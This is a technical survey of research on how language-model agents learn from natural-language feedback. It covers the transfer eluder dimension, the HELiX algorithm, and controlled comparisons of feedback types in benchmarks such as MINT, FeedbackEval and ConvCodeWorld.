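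Other researchers have found similar patterns in training. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the learner has to reproduce a text generated piece by piece. If it sees only the last piece of the text, the number of mistakes it makes can grow with the text's length. Under suitable conditions, seeing all the intermediate steps removes this dependence. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which describes a method for training models on written critiques, uses the transfer eluder dimension to argue that critiques can exponentially reduce the number of examples a model needs.

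### Richer feedback and plain reward

The PIN is a convenient case, because the feedback fits the structure of the problem so well. Xu and colleagues also prove a more general but weaker result, their Proposition 1. It concerns discriminative feedback, from which the verifier can tell two hypotheses apart whenever they predict different rewards. More exactly, there has to be a constant C such that, for every action a and every hypothesis η′,

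(r(a; η) − r(a; η′))² ≤ C × (the extra average loss of η′ on a when η is true).

If this holds, the transfer eluder dimension, with the loss multiplied by C, is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension of the same problem with rewards.

The proof starts with the longest list of actions that are independent under the feedback. For each action, two hypotheses have a small total loss on the earlier actions but disagree about the reward for this one. By the inequality above, the sum of their squared differences in reward on the earlier actions is also small. An agent that saw only rewards therefore couldn't have told the two apart either, so the same list is independent for it, and the longest list for rewards must be at least as long.

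Proposition 1 normally covers feedback that includes a clear verdict on the action, whatever else the teacher adds. It may not cover advice alone. For example, "Go back through the west door" doesn't reveal how good the last move was, so the proposition doesn't cover it, although it may be the most useful comment the agent gets. The proposition also compares each rich kind of feedback only with plain reward, so it doesn't rank two rich kinds against each other.

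It also applies only to an agent that interprets feedback correctly and can ignore whatever doesn't help. People and small models don't always manage this, as Shute's review and Gumaan's experiments show. If longer feedback lowered a model's scores on a benchmark, that would show that the model is not the kind of learner the theory describes, but it would not contradict the mathematics.

### HELiX

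Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm, HELiX (Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration), to show that an agent can learn efficiently whenever the dimension is small. At each turn, HELiX does the following:

1. It drops every hypothesis whose average loss so far is clearly higher than the lowest one.
2. If some action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action.
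3. Otherwise, it picks the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under that hypothesis.

Suppose HELiX is recommending films and has three remaining hypotheses about the user, who may like comedies, any film from the 1990s, or only comedies from the 1990s. A 1990s comedy fits all three, so HELiX recommends one without finding out which hypothesis is true. If the remaining hypotheses are instead that the user likes only 1990s films or only films from the 2000s, no film fits both, and HELiX has to recommend one that fits a single hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, HELiX earns the reward. If it is wrong, the user complains and HELiX can drop it.

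The third step is an old principle for bandit problems, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The second step is an addition that matters for language feedback, because a teacher may reveal what to do without revealing how much reward any action earns. The agent can stop exploring once an action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, because the set of hypotheses can only shrink and that action will stay best.

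Xu and colleagues prove that the regret of HELiX after T turns is at most of order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d,

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The average regret per turn therefore shrinks towards zero, though halving it takes 16 times as many turns. If the verifier's loss has a more helpful form, such as the squared error in the coin example, the regret grows only as √T, and four times as many turns are enough.

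This bound is informative only for long runs. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed T, so the bound helps only when it is below T, which requires T to be greater than d² × log N. For the PIN with corrections, d is 4 and N is 10,000, so T must exceed about 147 turns, even without the constants, whereas the agent needs only five attempts. The general bound therefore can't predict scores in a benchmark that stops after 5 or 20 turns. Those predictions have to come from counting within a particular task.

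Errors in the agent's understanding also weaken the guarantee. If the reward mapping is off by up to δ, the bound grows by 2δ each turn, or by 2 points over 20 turns when δ is 0.05. A verifier that makes systematic mistakes adds a similar amount to the bound, and more turns don't remove it.

No agent can list every possible hypothesis in words, so the practical version of HELiX uses a language model to generate a few (three in the experiments). The model generates hypotheses that fit the history and an action for each, then scores every action under every hypothesis. In one example from the game Battleship, the hypothesis was that a ship lay around square A5, and the model scored a shot at A5 as 1.0, one at E5 as 0.3 and one at E2 as 0.1. If one action has the top score under all the hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest score under any hypothesis. No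 separate verifier checks the hypotheses against the feedback, so the method depends on the model generating only hypotheses that fit.

### Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues tested HELiX on two games with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 Anthropic model that newer models have long since overtaken. In Battleship, the agent has 20 shots to sink three hidden ships. After each shot, it learns whether it hit a ship and, if so, the ship's size, and it sees the updated map. In Minesweeper, it has 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares on a grid without hitting a mine, and it sees the updated grid after each turn. The agent doesn't see its rewards, such as 0.5 points for a hit that doesn't sink a ship in Battleship or 0.2 for a safe square in Minesweeper.

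The main baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the same model writes out its reasoning and then names one action. HELiX earned more reward than this baseline in both games. A variant that also compared each action's score with the scores of random actions did better still. Xu and colleagues report the rewards only as curves, which for Battleship are averaged over 20 ship layouts.

HELiX also used far more computation than the baseline. It processed about 2.8 million tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) in Battleship, compared with 0.7 million for the baseline, and about 2.1 million in Minesweeper, compared with 0.55 million. A baseline that drew four answers per turn and took a vote would have used about as many tokens as HELiX. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from HELiX's exploration method and how much from the extra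 computation.

The experiments don't test the predictions in the PIN table, because Xu and colleagues never varied the type of feedback. Every agent saw the same kind of hit report or grid, and only the method for choosing actions changed. The 2025 version of the paper came closer with a third game, based on Wordle, in which the agent guesses a five-letter word. The researchers cut the usual feedback down to the first wrong letter, to match the second row of the table, and allowed ten guesses for each of 50 words. HELiX did better than the baseline there too. But the researchers didn't run the same agent with a bare verdict, a correction or the usual Wordle feedback, and any of these comparisons would have tested the theory's main claim.

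They did check one of their assumptions, that feedback is unbiased. If it is, the true hypothesis should almost always remain among those the agent is considering. They read ten Battleship games by hand and judged that it had remained in about 96% of steps. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and comes from one game, in which the feedback is never vague or wrong. A vague comment such as "this section feels thin" would be a harder test.

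Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, compare two versions of an algorithm that differ in what they extract from a comment. In their model, the user has K hidden requirements, such as "from the 1990s" or "a comedy", and the agent searches for them among H candidates. The first version can only detect when feedback contradicts the requirements it is currently testing, and the number of tests it needs grows with H. The second can also identify which requirement the last attempt violated, and its number of tests grows with K/p, where p is the chance that an informative comment reveals a missing requirement. With 200 candidates, four hidden requirements and p = 0.5, the second version needs 8 tests instead of 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Both versions receive the same comments, so the difference comes entirely from how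 the agent interprets them.

Li and colleagues found the expected pattern in the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the second version needed fewer tests as the number of candidates grew. On a film recommendation task, it succeeded 73% of the time with 20 attempts and 86% with 60. Given the same feedback and limits, the best ordinary prompting method reached 42% and 48%. Their guarantee for the second version assumes the agent never reads a false requirement into a comment. Agents can make this mistake in practice, so the algorithm treats each extracted requirement as a guess and tests it several times before relying on it.

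### Easy problems with an unbounded dimension

A small transfer eluder dimension shows that a problem is easy, but an easy problem can also have a large one. Xu and colleagues themselves give a counterexample in which the teacher always names a best action, whatever the agent does, and the rewards for the other actions could be anything. An agent can solve this problem after one comment. But the comment reveals nothing about how good the other actions are, so each remains independent of the rest, and adding actions can make the dimension arbitrarily large.

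The full solution in the PIN table avoids this problem because only one code earns a reward, so an agent that knows the PIN also knows that every other code earns 0. In a film recommender, "her favourite film is *Alien*" doesn't reveal the rewards for a thousand other films, but a recommender that only has to suggest one film doesn't need to know them. HELiX handles such cases in its second step, since all the remaining hypotheses agree on what to do.

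The counterexample affects predictions for some of the most common kinds of feedback. Future positive comments in LLF-Bench often name only a good action, so their dimension may be huge even when they make the task trivial. Xu and colleagues suspect that a problem's true difficulty lies between that of learning every reward and that of learning just enough to act well. They suggest building on the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure from recent work on bandits and reinforcement learning, but the existing algorithm for it can't be implemented directly with language models.

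## Controlled comparisons of feedback types

To test the predictions in the PIN table, researchers have to keep the task and the student fixed and change only the feedback. Nie and colleagues did roughly this in the summer of 2023, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as students and two tasks that now belong to LLF-Bench's optimization and poem families. Others have since run similar comparisons on household tasks, robot control and broken code. All the models are old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but how the scores changed with the feedback may still be useful.

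### One guess, three messages

In the first experiment, the student looks for the point where a hidden function of two variables is smallest. It starts at a random point, makes 10 guesses, and always sees its earlier guesses with the function's value at each. Nie and colleagues ran 10 trials per condition on four standard test functions.

Suppose the hidden function is

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 4)² + 2(x₂ + 1)²

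and the student guesses (1, 0), where f is 11. The slopes at that point are −6 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, so f falls if x₁ goes up or x₂ goes down. In paraphrase, the student would read one of these messages:

- no feedback: "You chose [1, 0] and the output was 11."
- non-directional feedback: the same, plus "Change x₁", because x₁ has the steeper slope.
- directional feedback: the same, plus "Increase x₁ and decrease x₂", with x₁ having the larger effect.

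The "no feedback" student still sees its score, which breaks LLF-Bench's rule that rewards stay hidden. But it is a useful baseline because it shows what natural-language feedback adds beyond the score when the student has the same number of attempts.

None of the messages specifies how far to move. Gradient descent, the standard method for such problems, multiplies each slope by a fixed learning rate and subtracts the result from the variable's current value. With a rate of 0.1, the next guess is (1.6, −0.4) and f drops to 6.48. With a rate of 1, the next guess is (7, −4) and f rises to 27, although both variables moved in the right direction. Nie and colleagues tuned the rate for gradient descent, while the language models had to choose their own steps.

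They scored the students by cumulative regret, the sum of the gaps between f and its minimum over all guesses, and by simple regret, the gap at the last guess alone. If the minimum were 0 and four guesses had the values 11, 6, 0 and 3, the cumulative regret would be 20 and the simple regret 3, even though the student had found the minimum on its third guess.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did better with feedback. Without it, GPT-3.5 often failed to find the minimum, whereas GPT-4 could gradually improve using its past scores. With feedback, the models' final guesses were about as good as those of gradient descent. Nie and colleagues also concluded that the stronger model could gain more even from the less informative message. This fits the theory, in which a capable student has fewer options to rule out.

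Nie and colleagues published these results as charts that average over the four functions, which have very different scales. For example, at the point (2, 0), the Booth function is 26 above its minimum and the Rosenbrock function is 1,601 above its minimum. Unless they rescaled the values, the averages may mostly reflect how the students did on Rosenbrock.

Oddly, GPT-4's final guesses were farther from the optimum than GPT-3.5's. Nie and colleagues suggest that the models' choice of step size and the 10-step limit may be responsible. Another possible cause is the prompt, which included a warning that repeating a guess would be penalized. A student that found the minimum on its sixth guess would have had to move away from it, unless the run stopped there, and simple regret would have reflected only its final guess. Scoring each student's best guess would have avoided this problem.

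Nie and colleagues also tried to produce feedback without a teacher. In a second call, they gave the same model the past guesses and scores and asked how the input should change. Students given this synthesised feedback did clearly better than students without feedback, but worse than those given the true gradient. The student could have worked out everything in the advice from its own history, so an ideal agent would have gained nothing from it. The improvement must have come from the extra computation or from the way the advice presented the history.

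Two variables are also an easy case. A random step moves both in the right direction with probability 1/4, but with 20 variables the probability is about one in a million. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) generalise this argument in *Feedback Descent*. They show that, under idealised assumptions, the number of steps needed with directional feedback doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, while methods that use only scores or preferences slow down exponentially as dimensions are added. If so, tests on two-variable functions probably understate the value of directional feedback on larger problems.

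### Knowing which input to change

The gradient in these tests referred to the student's own inputs. Often, though, a teacher can only comment on the result. For example, a customer says the coffee is too hot, and the barista has to know which dial controls the temperature. *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) introduces a software library for this problem. The library records how a program computes its output and gives the record to a language model along with the feedback.

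In one of their examples, a program turns x = −1 into 2 by a "negative scaling", adds 1 to get 3, and multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. The feedback is that the output should be larger. A model that can see these steps can work out that lowering x raises both factors, while one that sees only the input, the output and the feedback has to guess which way to change x.

Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan compared these two situations on 30 randomly generated numerical problems, with GPT-4 as the model. The feedback was limited to "larger" or "smaller". GPT-4 matched Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, when it had the record, but struggled to find the solution without it. Directional feedback was therefore much more useful when the model could connect the output to something it controlled.

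They also tested the library on three of LLF-Bench's robot-arm tasks: reaching a point, pushing a puck, and picking one up and placing it. The model wrote a Python program to control the arm and revised it 30 times, each time after observing one run of up to 10 steps. It received every type of feedback that LLF-Bench had for these tasks. The method that combined the record with a memory of earlier programs did best, including from starting positions that weren't used in training. When the researchers hid the record, performance fell sharply.

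That drop is hard to attribute to a single cause, because LLF-Bench's comments on each step were inside the record, and hiding the record seems to have removed them along with the details of the computation. An older method, OPRO, received the comments without the record. It did about as well as the new method without its memory on the pushing task, but on the reaching task it started well and then got worse.

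The averages also don't show how individual runs went. Except in the reaching task, most runs ended with a program that either nearly always worked or nearly always failed, so the curves mainly show how long it took to find a working program. With 10 runs per method, a single lucky run can move the average by 10 points. Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan also had to add a sentence explaining the goal of the pushing and pick-and-place tasks, because LLF-Bench's instruction gave little more than the task's name. Without that sentence, none of the language-model methods worked, even with full feedback.

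Such results can also depend on how much of a run the model is shown. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) lists three decisions that engineers still have to make largely without guidance: the starting program or text, the number of steps shown per run, and the number of runs shown together.

### Keeping only the better prompt

In Nie and colleagues' second experiment, one model wrote poems and another wrote instructions for it. The poet saw the assignment and the current instruction, but not its earlier poems or the comments on them, so feedback could affect its poems only through the instruction. The four assignments were to write poems with 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables in every line, and the reward was the share of lines with the correct number of syllables.

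After each round, the second model proposes a new instruction, which replaces the current one only if its poems' average reward is at least as high. If four successive instructions had average rewards of 0.50, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.55, the instruction in use would score 0.50, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.65. Under this rule, the score never falls, and any better proposal raises it. Nie and colleagues reported reliable improvement over 10 rounds on all four assignments. They compared their method with Reflexion, which has no such rule and can get worse between rounds.

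The rule works just as well with random proposals. Suppose the average rewards of possible instructions were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of ten random instructions would then score about 0.91 on average, without any learning from feedback. A fair test of the feedback would give Reflexion the same rule, or run Nie and colleagues' method with the rule but without feedback.

The guarantee also assumes that the average rewards are known exactly, but in practice they have to be estimated from a few poems. Suppose each poem either passes or fails, the old instruction succeeds 60% of the time and the new one 50%, and each gets five poems. The new instruction will match or beat the old one, and so replace it, in about half of such tests.

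*Feedback Descent* uses a similar rule with written comparisons. An evaluator compares a new candidate with the best one so far, picks the better one and explains why, and the model reads all the explanations before its next attempt. Lee and colleagues used this method to improve prompts for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four benchmarks. The average score was 62.4%, compared with 61.3% for GEPA, which also uses written feedback, and 51.1% for GRPO, which learns from scores alone. The gap of about 11 points between Feedback Descent and GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of written feedback, because GRPO changes the model's weights instead of its prompt, and Lee and colleagues took the GEPA and GRPO scores from an earlier paper.

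Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, ran a more direct check by making the feedback wrong. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve its own prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operators. The feedback normally compared the model's answer with the correct one, but in some runs the researchers replaced the correct answer with a false one. If the comments worked like gradients, this should have produced worse prompts, but they found no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three tasks. With 30 runs in each of the main conditions, they had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect in a given comparison. Removing the answers did reduce accuracy on the logic puzzles, though not on the other tasks.

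Their explanation is that the improved prompts mostly contained general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid answering "unknown". Such advice can help even when the feedback is wrong about a particular question. The correct answer to one science question also helps little with the next, whereas feedback such as "this line has one syllable too many" concerns a rule that applies to every later poem. The result is therefore not evidence that a student revising a particular answer could ignore mistakes in the feedback.

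Melcer and colleagues also tested keeping only prompts that do better on a separate set of questions. This brought no significant improvement in their main comparisons. But they could do only five runs per condition with this rule, so each comparison had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting even a large effect.

### Comments on the past and advice for the future

Xi and colleagues tested hindsight feedback separately from future feedback, which they call foresight. Unlike Nie and colleagues, they trained small agents from scratch, so their experiment shows how feedback affects training more than how a large model uses it within a conversation. The agents learned from recordings of an expert program to which the researchers had added random mistakes. Each recorded step included the reward and, depending on the condition, a comment on the last action, advice on the next one, both or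 neither.

The agents that averaged 47.81% with one wording per template had trained on both types. Agents trained without language averaged 37.95% over the same four environments. GPT-4's feedback in the main tests put agents at a disadvantage if they had never learned to read any. Xi and colleagues therefore repeated two of the tests with the kind of feedback that each agent knew from its training:

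| Feedback in training and testing | HomeGrid, familiar tasks | Messenger, a new task after 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.235 | 0.323 |
| hindsight | 0.260 | 0.450 |
| future | 0.305 | 0.512 |
| both | 0.325 | 0.623 |

The numbers are average rewards. HomeGrid simulates a house on a grid, and Messenger is a game in which the agent delivers a message while avoiding enemies. The HomeGrid agents learned from one wording of each template, while the Messenger agents learned from many wordings of each.

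Future feedback helped more than hindsight in both environments, and the gain from combining them was almost the sum of their separate gains. In HomeGrid, hindsight alone added 0.025, future feedback alone added 0.070, and the two together added 0.090. The future feedback came from an expert that knew the right next action, so an agent that understood and followed all of it would have had little use for hindsight and would have scored far above 0.305. These agents evidently hadn't learned to follow the advice reliably, so a second, partly redundant comment could still help.

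A smaller HomeGrid experiment shows when hindsight feedback is useful. Xi and colleagues forced agents to make a mistake and checked how often the next action matched the expert's. After a step in the wrong direction, agents with hindsight feedback matched the expert 46.2% of the time, compared with 37.6% for agents without language. The figures were 41.8% and 37.4% after agents wrongly picked up or dropped an object, and 24.8% and 23.5% after they used the wrong action on a rubbish bin. This pattern fits the expectation that being told an action was wrong helps more when fewer alternatives remain. A wrong turn or a mistaken pickup usually has an obvious opposite, but a bin may open by pedalling, lifting or grasping, so ruling out one action leaves two.

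In Messenger, the agents without language did surprisingly well, and training on one wording of a single feedback type didn't improve on them. The feedback did help when GPT-4 varied its wording in training. Across all four environments, language feedback helped most on tasks of medium difficulty. Easy tasks left little to improve, and the agents seem to have been unable to use the feedback on the hardest ones.

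### Longer feedback on broken code

Code suits these comparisons because tests can check the result and real tools already produce different kinds of feedback. In *Improving Parallel Program Performance with LLM Optimizers via Agent-System Interfaces* (2024), GPT-4o decides how to distribute a program's work and data over a computer's processors. A failed attempt may produce only an obscure error about a "stride". A keyword-matching program can add an explanation ("memory layout is unexpected") and a suggestion, such as changing the layout or using another type of processor. On the three programs used for the comparison, raw output with both additions consistently beat every version with less feedback. The suggestions also include specialist knowledge, such as the fact that most tasks run faster on graphics processors, so the added feedback provided knowledge as well as clearer wording.

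*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the same 572 faulty pieces of Python code with six kinds of feedback. The table shows the average share that the models repaired in one attempt.

| Feedback | What the model reads | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| mixed | test, compiler, minimal and expert feedback together | 63.6% |
| expert | advice from a model that sees the correct code | 62.9% |
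| test | failed tests and the expected results | 57.9% |
| minimal | a fixed sentence saying that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| compiler | warnings from a program that checks code without running it | 49.2% |
| skilled | advice from a model that doesn't see the correct code | 48.8% |

Minimal feedback is binary, so it is a natural baseline. The feedback gain over this baseline is 9.8 points for expert advice and 4.8 for test results. The gain is negative for both compiler warnings and advice from the unprivileged model across all five students. In one example, the code passed too many arguments to a function. The unprivileged adviser raised several other issues, and the student responded with a more complicated program that still had the original error.

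The two negative results conflict with different assumptions of the theory. The theory assumes unbiased feedback, but an adviser that misdiagnoses bugs may be giving biased feedback. Compiler warnings are usually accurate but often irrelevant, and an ideal agent would lose nothing by reading them. These students apparently did worse with them, perhaps because they tried to fix whatever the warnings mentioned. The harm also depended on the task. On bugs from real software projects, the unprivileged adviser's comments did about as well as the bare verdict (43.4% and 43.5%), and expert advice alone did slightly better than the long mixed message (58.4% and 56.4%).

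Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvCodeWorld*, let models revise their code for up to 10 turns on 1,140 programming problems. They combined compiler messages with test results and with comments from GPT-4o, which played either a novice or an expert. The novice mostly put the available error messages into plain words, sometimes adding a guess, while the expert saw the correct code. Here are the shares of problems solved by three of their 21 models:

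| Feedback | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | Qwen1.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, one attempt | 46.0% | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| all test results | 70.5% | 46.1% | 45.3% |
| all test results and novice | 72.5% | 56.6% | 54.3% |
| expert | 89.7% | 85.4% | 75.9% |
| all test results and expert | 92.5% | 85.6% | 57.1% |

The first row allows only one attempt, so the difference between it and the others includes the benefit of retrying. The later rows are easier to compare because they all allow the same number of turns. The novice's comments added 2 points to GPT-4's score and 10.5 to DeepSeek-Coder's, although most of their content was already in the test results. This result, like the one for synthesised feedback in Nie and colleagues' experiment, suggests that a weaker student can need help interpreting information it already has.

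Adding test results to the expert's advice lowered Qwen1.5-32B's score from 75.9% to 57.1% but raised GPT-4's by 2.8 points. Han and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to use complex feedback.

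## MINT: feedback from a simulated user

MINT, a forerunner of ConvCodeWorld's simulated novice and expert, is a benchmark in which GPT-4 plays a user who comments on another model's work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it because most tests at the time scored only a model's first answer. But in a collection of 94,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, about 73% had more than one turn. They presented *MINT* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

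MINT tests each student model with and without GPT-4's comments, on the same problems and with the same number of turns. LLF-Bench's own results don't include this comparison.

### Five turns and two proposals

The 586 problems come from eight existing test sets.

| Type | Sources | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | mathematics (GSM8K, MATH, TheoremQA), exam questions (MMLU), questions about Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA) | 316 |
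| Household tasks | ALFWorld | 134 |
| Code | HumanEval, MBPP | 136 |

On each turn, the student can write out its reasoning. It then either runs Python code and sees the output, or proposes a solution. It has five turns and can propose at most two solutions. In the household tasks, it acts by calling Python functions such as goto("drawer 1"). For reasoning problems it can search Wikipedia, and for code problems it can try its program on a published test before proposing it.

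In the basic condition, the student works for what Wang and colleagues call a lazy user, who only checks proposed solutions. If the first solution is wrong, the user replies "Your answer is wrong." The run ends when the student proposes a correct solution, proposes a second wrong one or runs out of turns. The student can therefore act on at most one verdict.

In the feedback condition, GPT-4 also comments after every turn. It sees the whole transcript, including the lazy user's verdict, but not the correct solution. It is prompted to act like a teacher and guide the student without giving the answer away. Before starting, each student reads one worked example, which includes a teacher's comments only in the feedback condition.

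### A cubic equation in four turns

Wang and colleagues show a run in which GPT-3.5 must find the product of the three roots of x³ − 3x − 5 = 0. For a cubic equation ax³ + bx² + cx + d = 0, the product is −d/a. Here a is 1 and d is −5, so the answer is 5.

GPT-3.5 used the right formula, but on its first turn it entered d as 5 instead of −5 and got −5. GPT-4 approved the calculation and told GPT-3.5 to submit the result. When GPT-3.5 proposed −5 on its second turn, the lazy user rejected it. GPT-4 then told GPT-3.5 that it had used the wrong formula and should calculate (−1)³ × k/a, with k = −5. GPT-3.5 did so on its third turn, got 5, and proposed it successfully on its fourth.

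GPT-4's formula is the same as the student's, since (−1)³ × k/a equals −k/a. The student's actual mistake was the sign of d. GPT-4 used the correct value in its own version but never mentioned the error. It also gave the student the complete calculation, against its instructions. GPT-4 pointed out a problem only after the lazy user had marked the answer wrong, and the student would have received that verdict anyway. A student told only that −5 was wrong might have found the missing sign by itself.

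### The gain from each extra turn

To measure how much students benefit from more turns without comments, Wang and colleagues limit them to one, two, three, four or five turns. Each limit requires a new set of runs, and the student knows the limit. They then fit a straight line to the five success rates by least squares (the line with the smallest total squared error) and report its slope. With limits of 1 to 5, whose average is 3, the slope is

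b = Σ (k − 3) × SR(k) / Σ (k − 3)²

where SR(k) is the success rate with k turns. For GPT-3.5 this gives

b = (−2 × 2.7 − 1 × 16.9 + 0 × 24.1 + 1 × 31.7 + 2 × 36.2) / 10 = 8.18,

or about 8.2 points per turn. The table compares it with two models from Anthropic and a small open model from Meta.

| Student | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.7% | 16.9% | 24.1% | 31.7% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
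| Claude Instant 1 | 12.1% | 32.2% | 39.2% | 44.4% | 45.9% | 8.0 |
| Claude 2 | 26.4% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 39.8% | 39.9% | 3.1 |
| CodeLLaMA-7B, base | 0.3% | 4.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 1.1 |

Claude 2 scored much higher than Claude Instant with a limit of one turn, but Claude Instant scored higher with a limit of three. Ranking the two models by their first answers would therefore give the wrong order for longer conversations. CodeLLaMA's score fell when the limit rose from four turns to five, which is possible because each limit was tested in separate runs.

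The slope is only a rough summary because the benefit of extra turns shrinks quickly. GPT-3.5 gained 14.2 points from the second turn and 4.5 from the fifth. The slope also combines the value of the code's output with the value of another attempt. A student with one turn has to answer immediately, but with two it can run some code first or propose a second solution after the first fails.

### The feedback gain over the lazy user

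MINT measures the feedback gain relative to the lazy user, with five turns in both conditions. Wang and colleagues measured it for GPT-4 and 20 other models, 16 of them open. The table shows a selection. "Base" models are trained only to predict text, while "instruct" and "chat" models are trained further to follow instructions.

| Student | Lazy user | With GPT-4's comments | Gain | Reasoning | Household | Code |
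|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA-7B, instruct | 8.7% | 25.9% | +17.2 | +9.2 | +45.5 | +8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.2% | 51.4% | +15.2 | +13.6 | +24.6 | +9.6 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B, base | 28.2% | 42.7% | +14.5 | +13.0 | +20.9 | +11.8 |
| Claude 2 | 39.9% | 50.0% | +10.1 | +2.8 | +26.9 | +10.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, base | 26.4% | 35.3% | +8.9 | +3.8 | +14.2 | +15.4 |
| Lemur-70B, chat | 37.0% | 43.7% | +6.7 | +0.9 | +9.0 | +17.6 |
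| Claude Instant 1 | 45.9% | 52.4% | +6.5 | +4.4 | +6.0 | +11.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, chat | 7.3% | 9.0% | +1.7 | +1.0 | +2.2 | +2.9 |
| GPT-4 | 69.5% | 68.8% | −0.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −2.9 |

All 20 models did better with the simulated user's feedback, by 1.7 to 17.2 points. Retrying alone can't explain these gains, because the models had the same number of turns and proposals without it. Later experiments control for retrying more strictly.

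Much of the overall gain comes from the household tasks, which make up 23% of the problems but account for about 60% of the extra successes for both CodeLLaMA-7B and Claude 2. CodeLLaMA-34B completed 63.4% of the household tasks without comments and 84.3% with them, which matched GPT-4's score without comments. By contrast, Lemur gained less than one point on reasoning problems.

When GPT-4 commented on its own work, its overall score fell by 0.7 points, or four problems out of 586. The *MINT* project page (2024) describes the benefit of this self-feedback as limited, with a slight improvement only in household tasks, which amounted to one task out of 134. Self-feedback uses extra computation too, so extra computation on commentary isn't enough to raise scores in this setting. Nie and colleagues found a benefit from self-written feedback, but on numerical problems, where a summary of past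 scores may help more.

The result also suggests that the other students gained because GPT-4 could solve many problems that they couldn't.

### What the comments need to contain

Wang and colleagues then varied the feedback while keeping GPT-3.5 as the student and GPT-4 as the teacher. The table gives the changes from the lazy-user condition, in which GPT-3.5 solved 35.9% of the problems in this experiment.

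| GPT-4's feedback | Reasoning | Household | Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text after every turn | +13.4 | +24.6 | +9.6 | +15.1 |
| "good" or "bad" after every turn | +2.2 | +6.0 | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| text only after a proposed solution | +5.3 | +4.5 | +0.7 | +4.1 |
| text after every turn, from a teacher that sees the solution | +16.9 | −9.0 | +18.4 | +11.4 |

The binary condition adds many more verdicts than the lazy user gives, but these account for only 2.7 of the 15.1 points gained. Most of the gain came from the rest of the text, as the theory of richer feedback would predict for a reliable teacher. But GPT-4's verdicts weren't always reliable, and it approved a wrong result in the cubic equation. Binary feedback helped most in the household tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that it let the student abandon a bad first action there and go back.

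Giving text feedback only after proposed solutions added 4.1 points. Wang and colleagues compare this condition to Reflexion. The test is rather strict because MINT ends the run after the second proposal, so the student can use only one such comment, and by then the lazy user has already told it that its first proposal was wrong. The student that received text after every turn could use up to four comments and correct a mistake before using up a proposal. For code, both reduced forms of feedback added only one solved problem out of 136.

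Showing GPT-4 the correct solution improved its feedback on reasoning and code tasks but made it worse on household tasks. GPT-3.5 completed 66.4% of the household tasks with comments from a GPT-4 that hadn't seen the solution and 32.8% with comments from one that had. The second figure is also 8.95 percentage points lower than with no comments at all, but this evidence is much weaker. The difference is only 12 tasks, about one and a half standard errors if the two runs are independent, so it might be due to chance.

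Wang and colleagues suspect that the reference solution confused the teacher when the student took a different route, a weakness that LLF-Bench's ALFWorld feedback shares. In the solution they print for putting two pepper shakers in a drawer, the agent searches shelves, drawers and countertops for the first shaker, then repeats much of the search to find the second. A teacher that compared a direct route with this inefficient one could easily object to good moves.

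Another possible cause is that the reference and the student use different commands. The reference opens a drawer with "open" and picks up an object with "take", while the student's functions are named "open_receptacle" and "take_from". A teacher that copied the reference would have recommended commands that don't work. Wang and colleagues don't report whether this happened. LLF-Bench's program has the list of valid commands, which should prevent this problem.

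### Seven models as teachers

MINT can also compare how well models give feedback. Wang and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the model receiving feedback and had seven models write it. The table includes each feedback-writing model's own success rate with the lazy user.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Change in GPT-3.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.5% | +15.2 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B, instruct | 17.1% | +3.2 |
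| CodeLLaMA-34B, base | 28.2% | +2.4 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 45.9% | +1.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, base | 26.4% | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5, 16k version | 40.3% | −10.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, chat | 17.9% | −14.0 |

Three of the seven teachers lowered the student's score, two of them by more than 10 points. One of these was a version of GPT-3.5 that can read longer texts and solves slightly more problems than the student. Its comments did far more harm than GPT-4's comments on its own work. Model-written feedback can therefore be much worse than no feedback, and it did more harm here than the feedback from FeedbackEval's unprivileged adviser.

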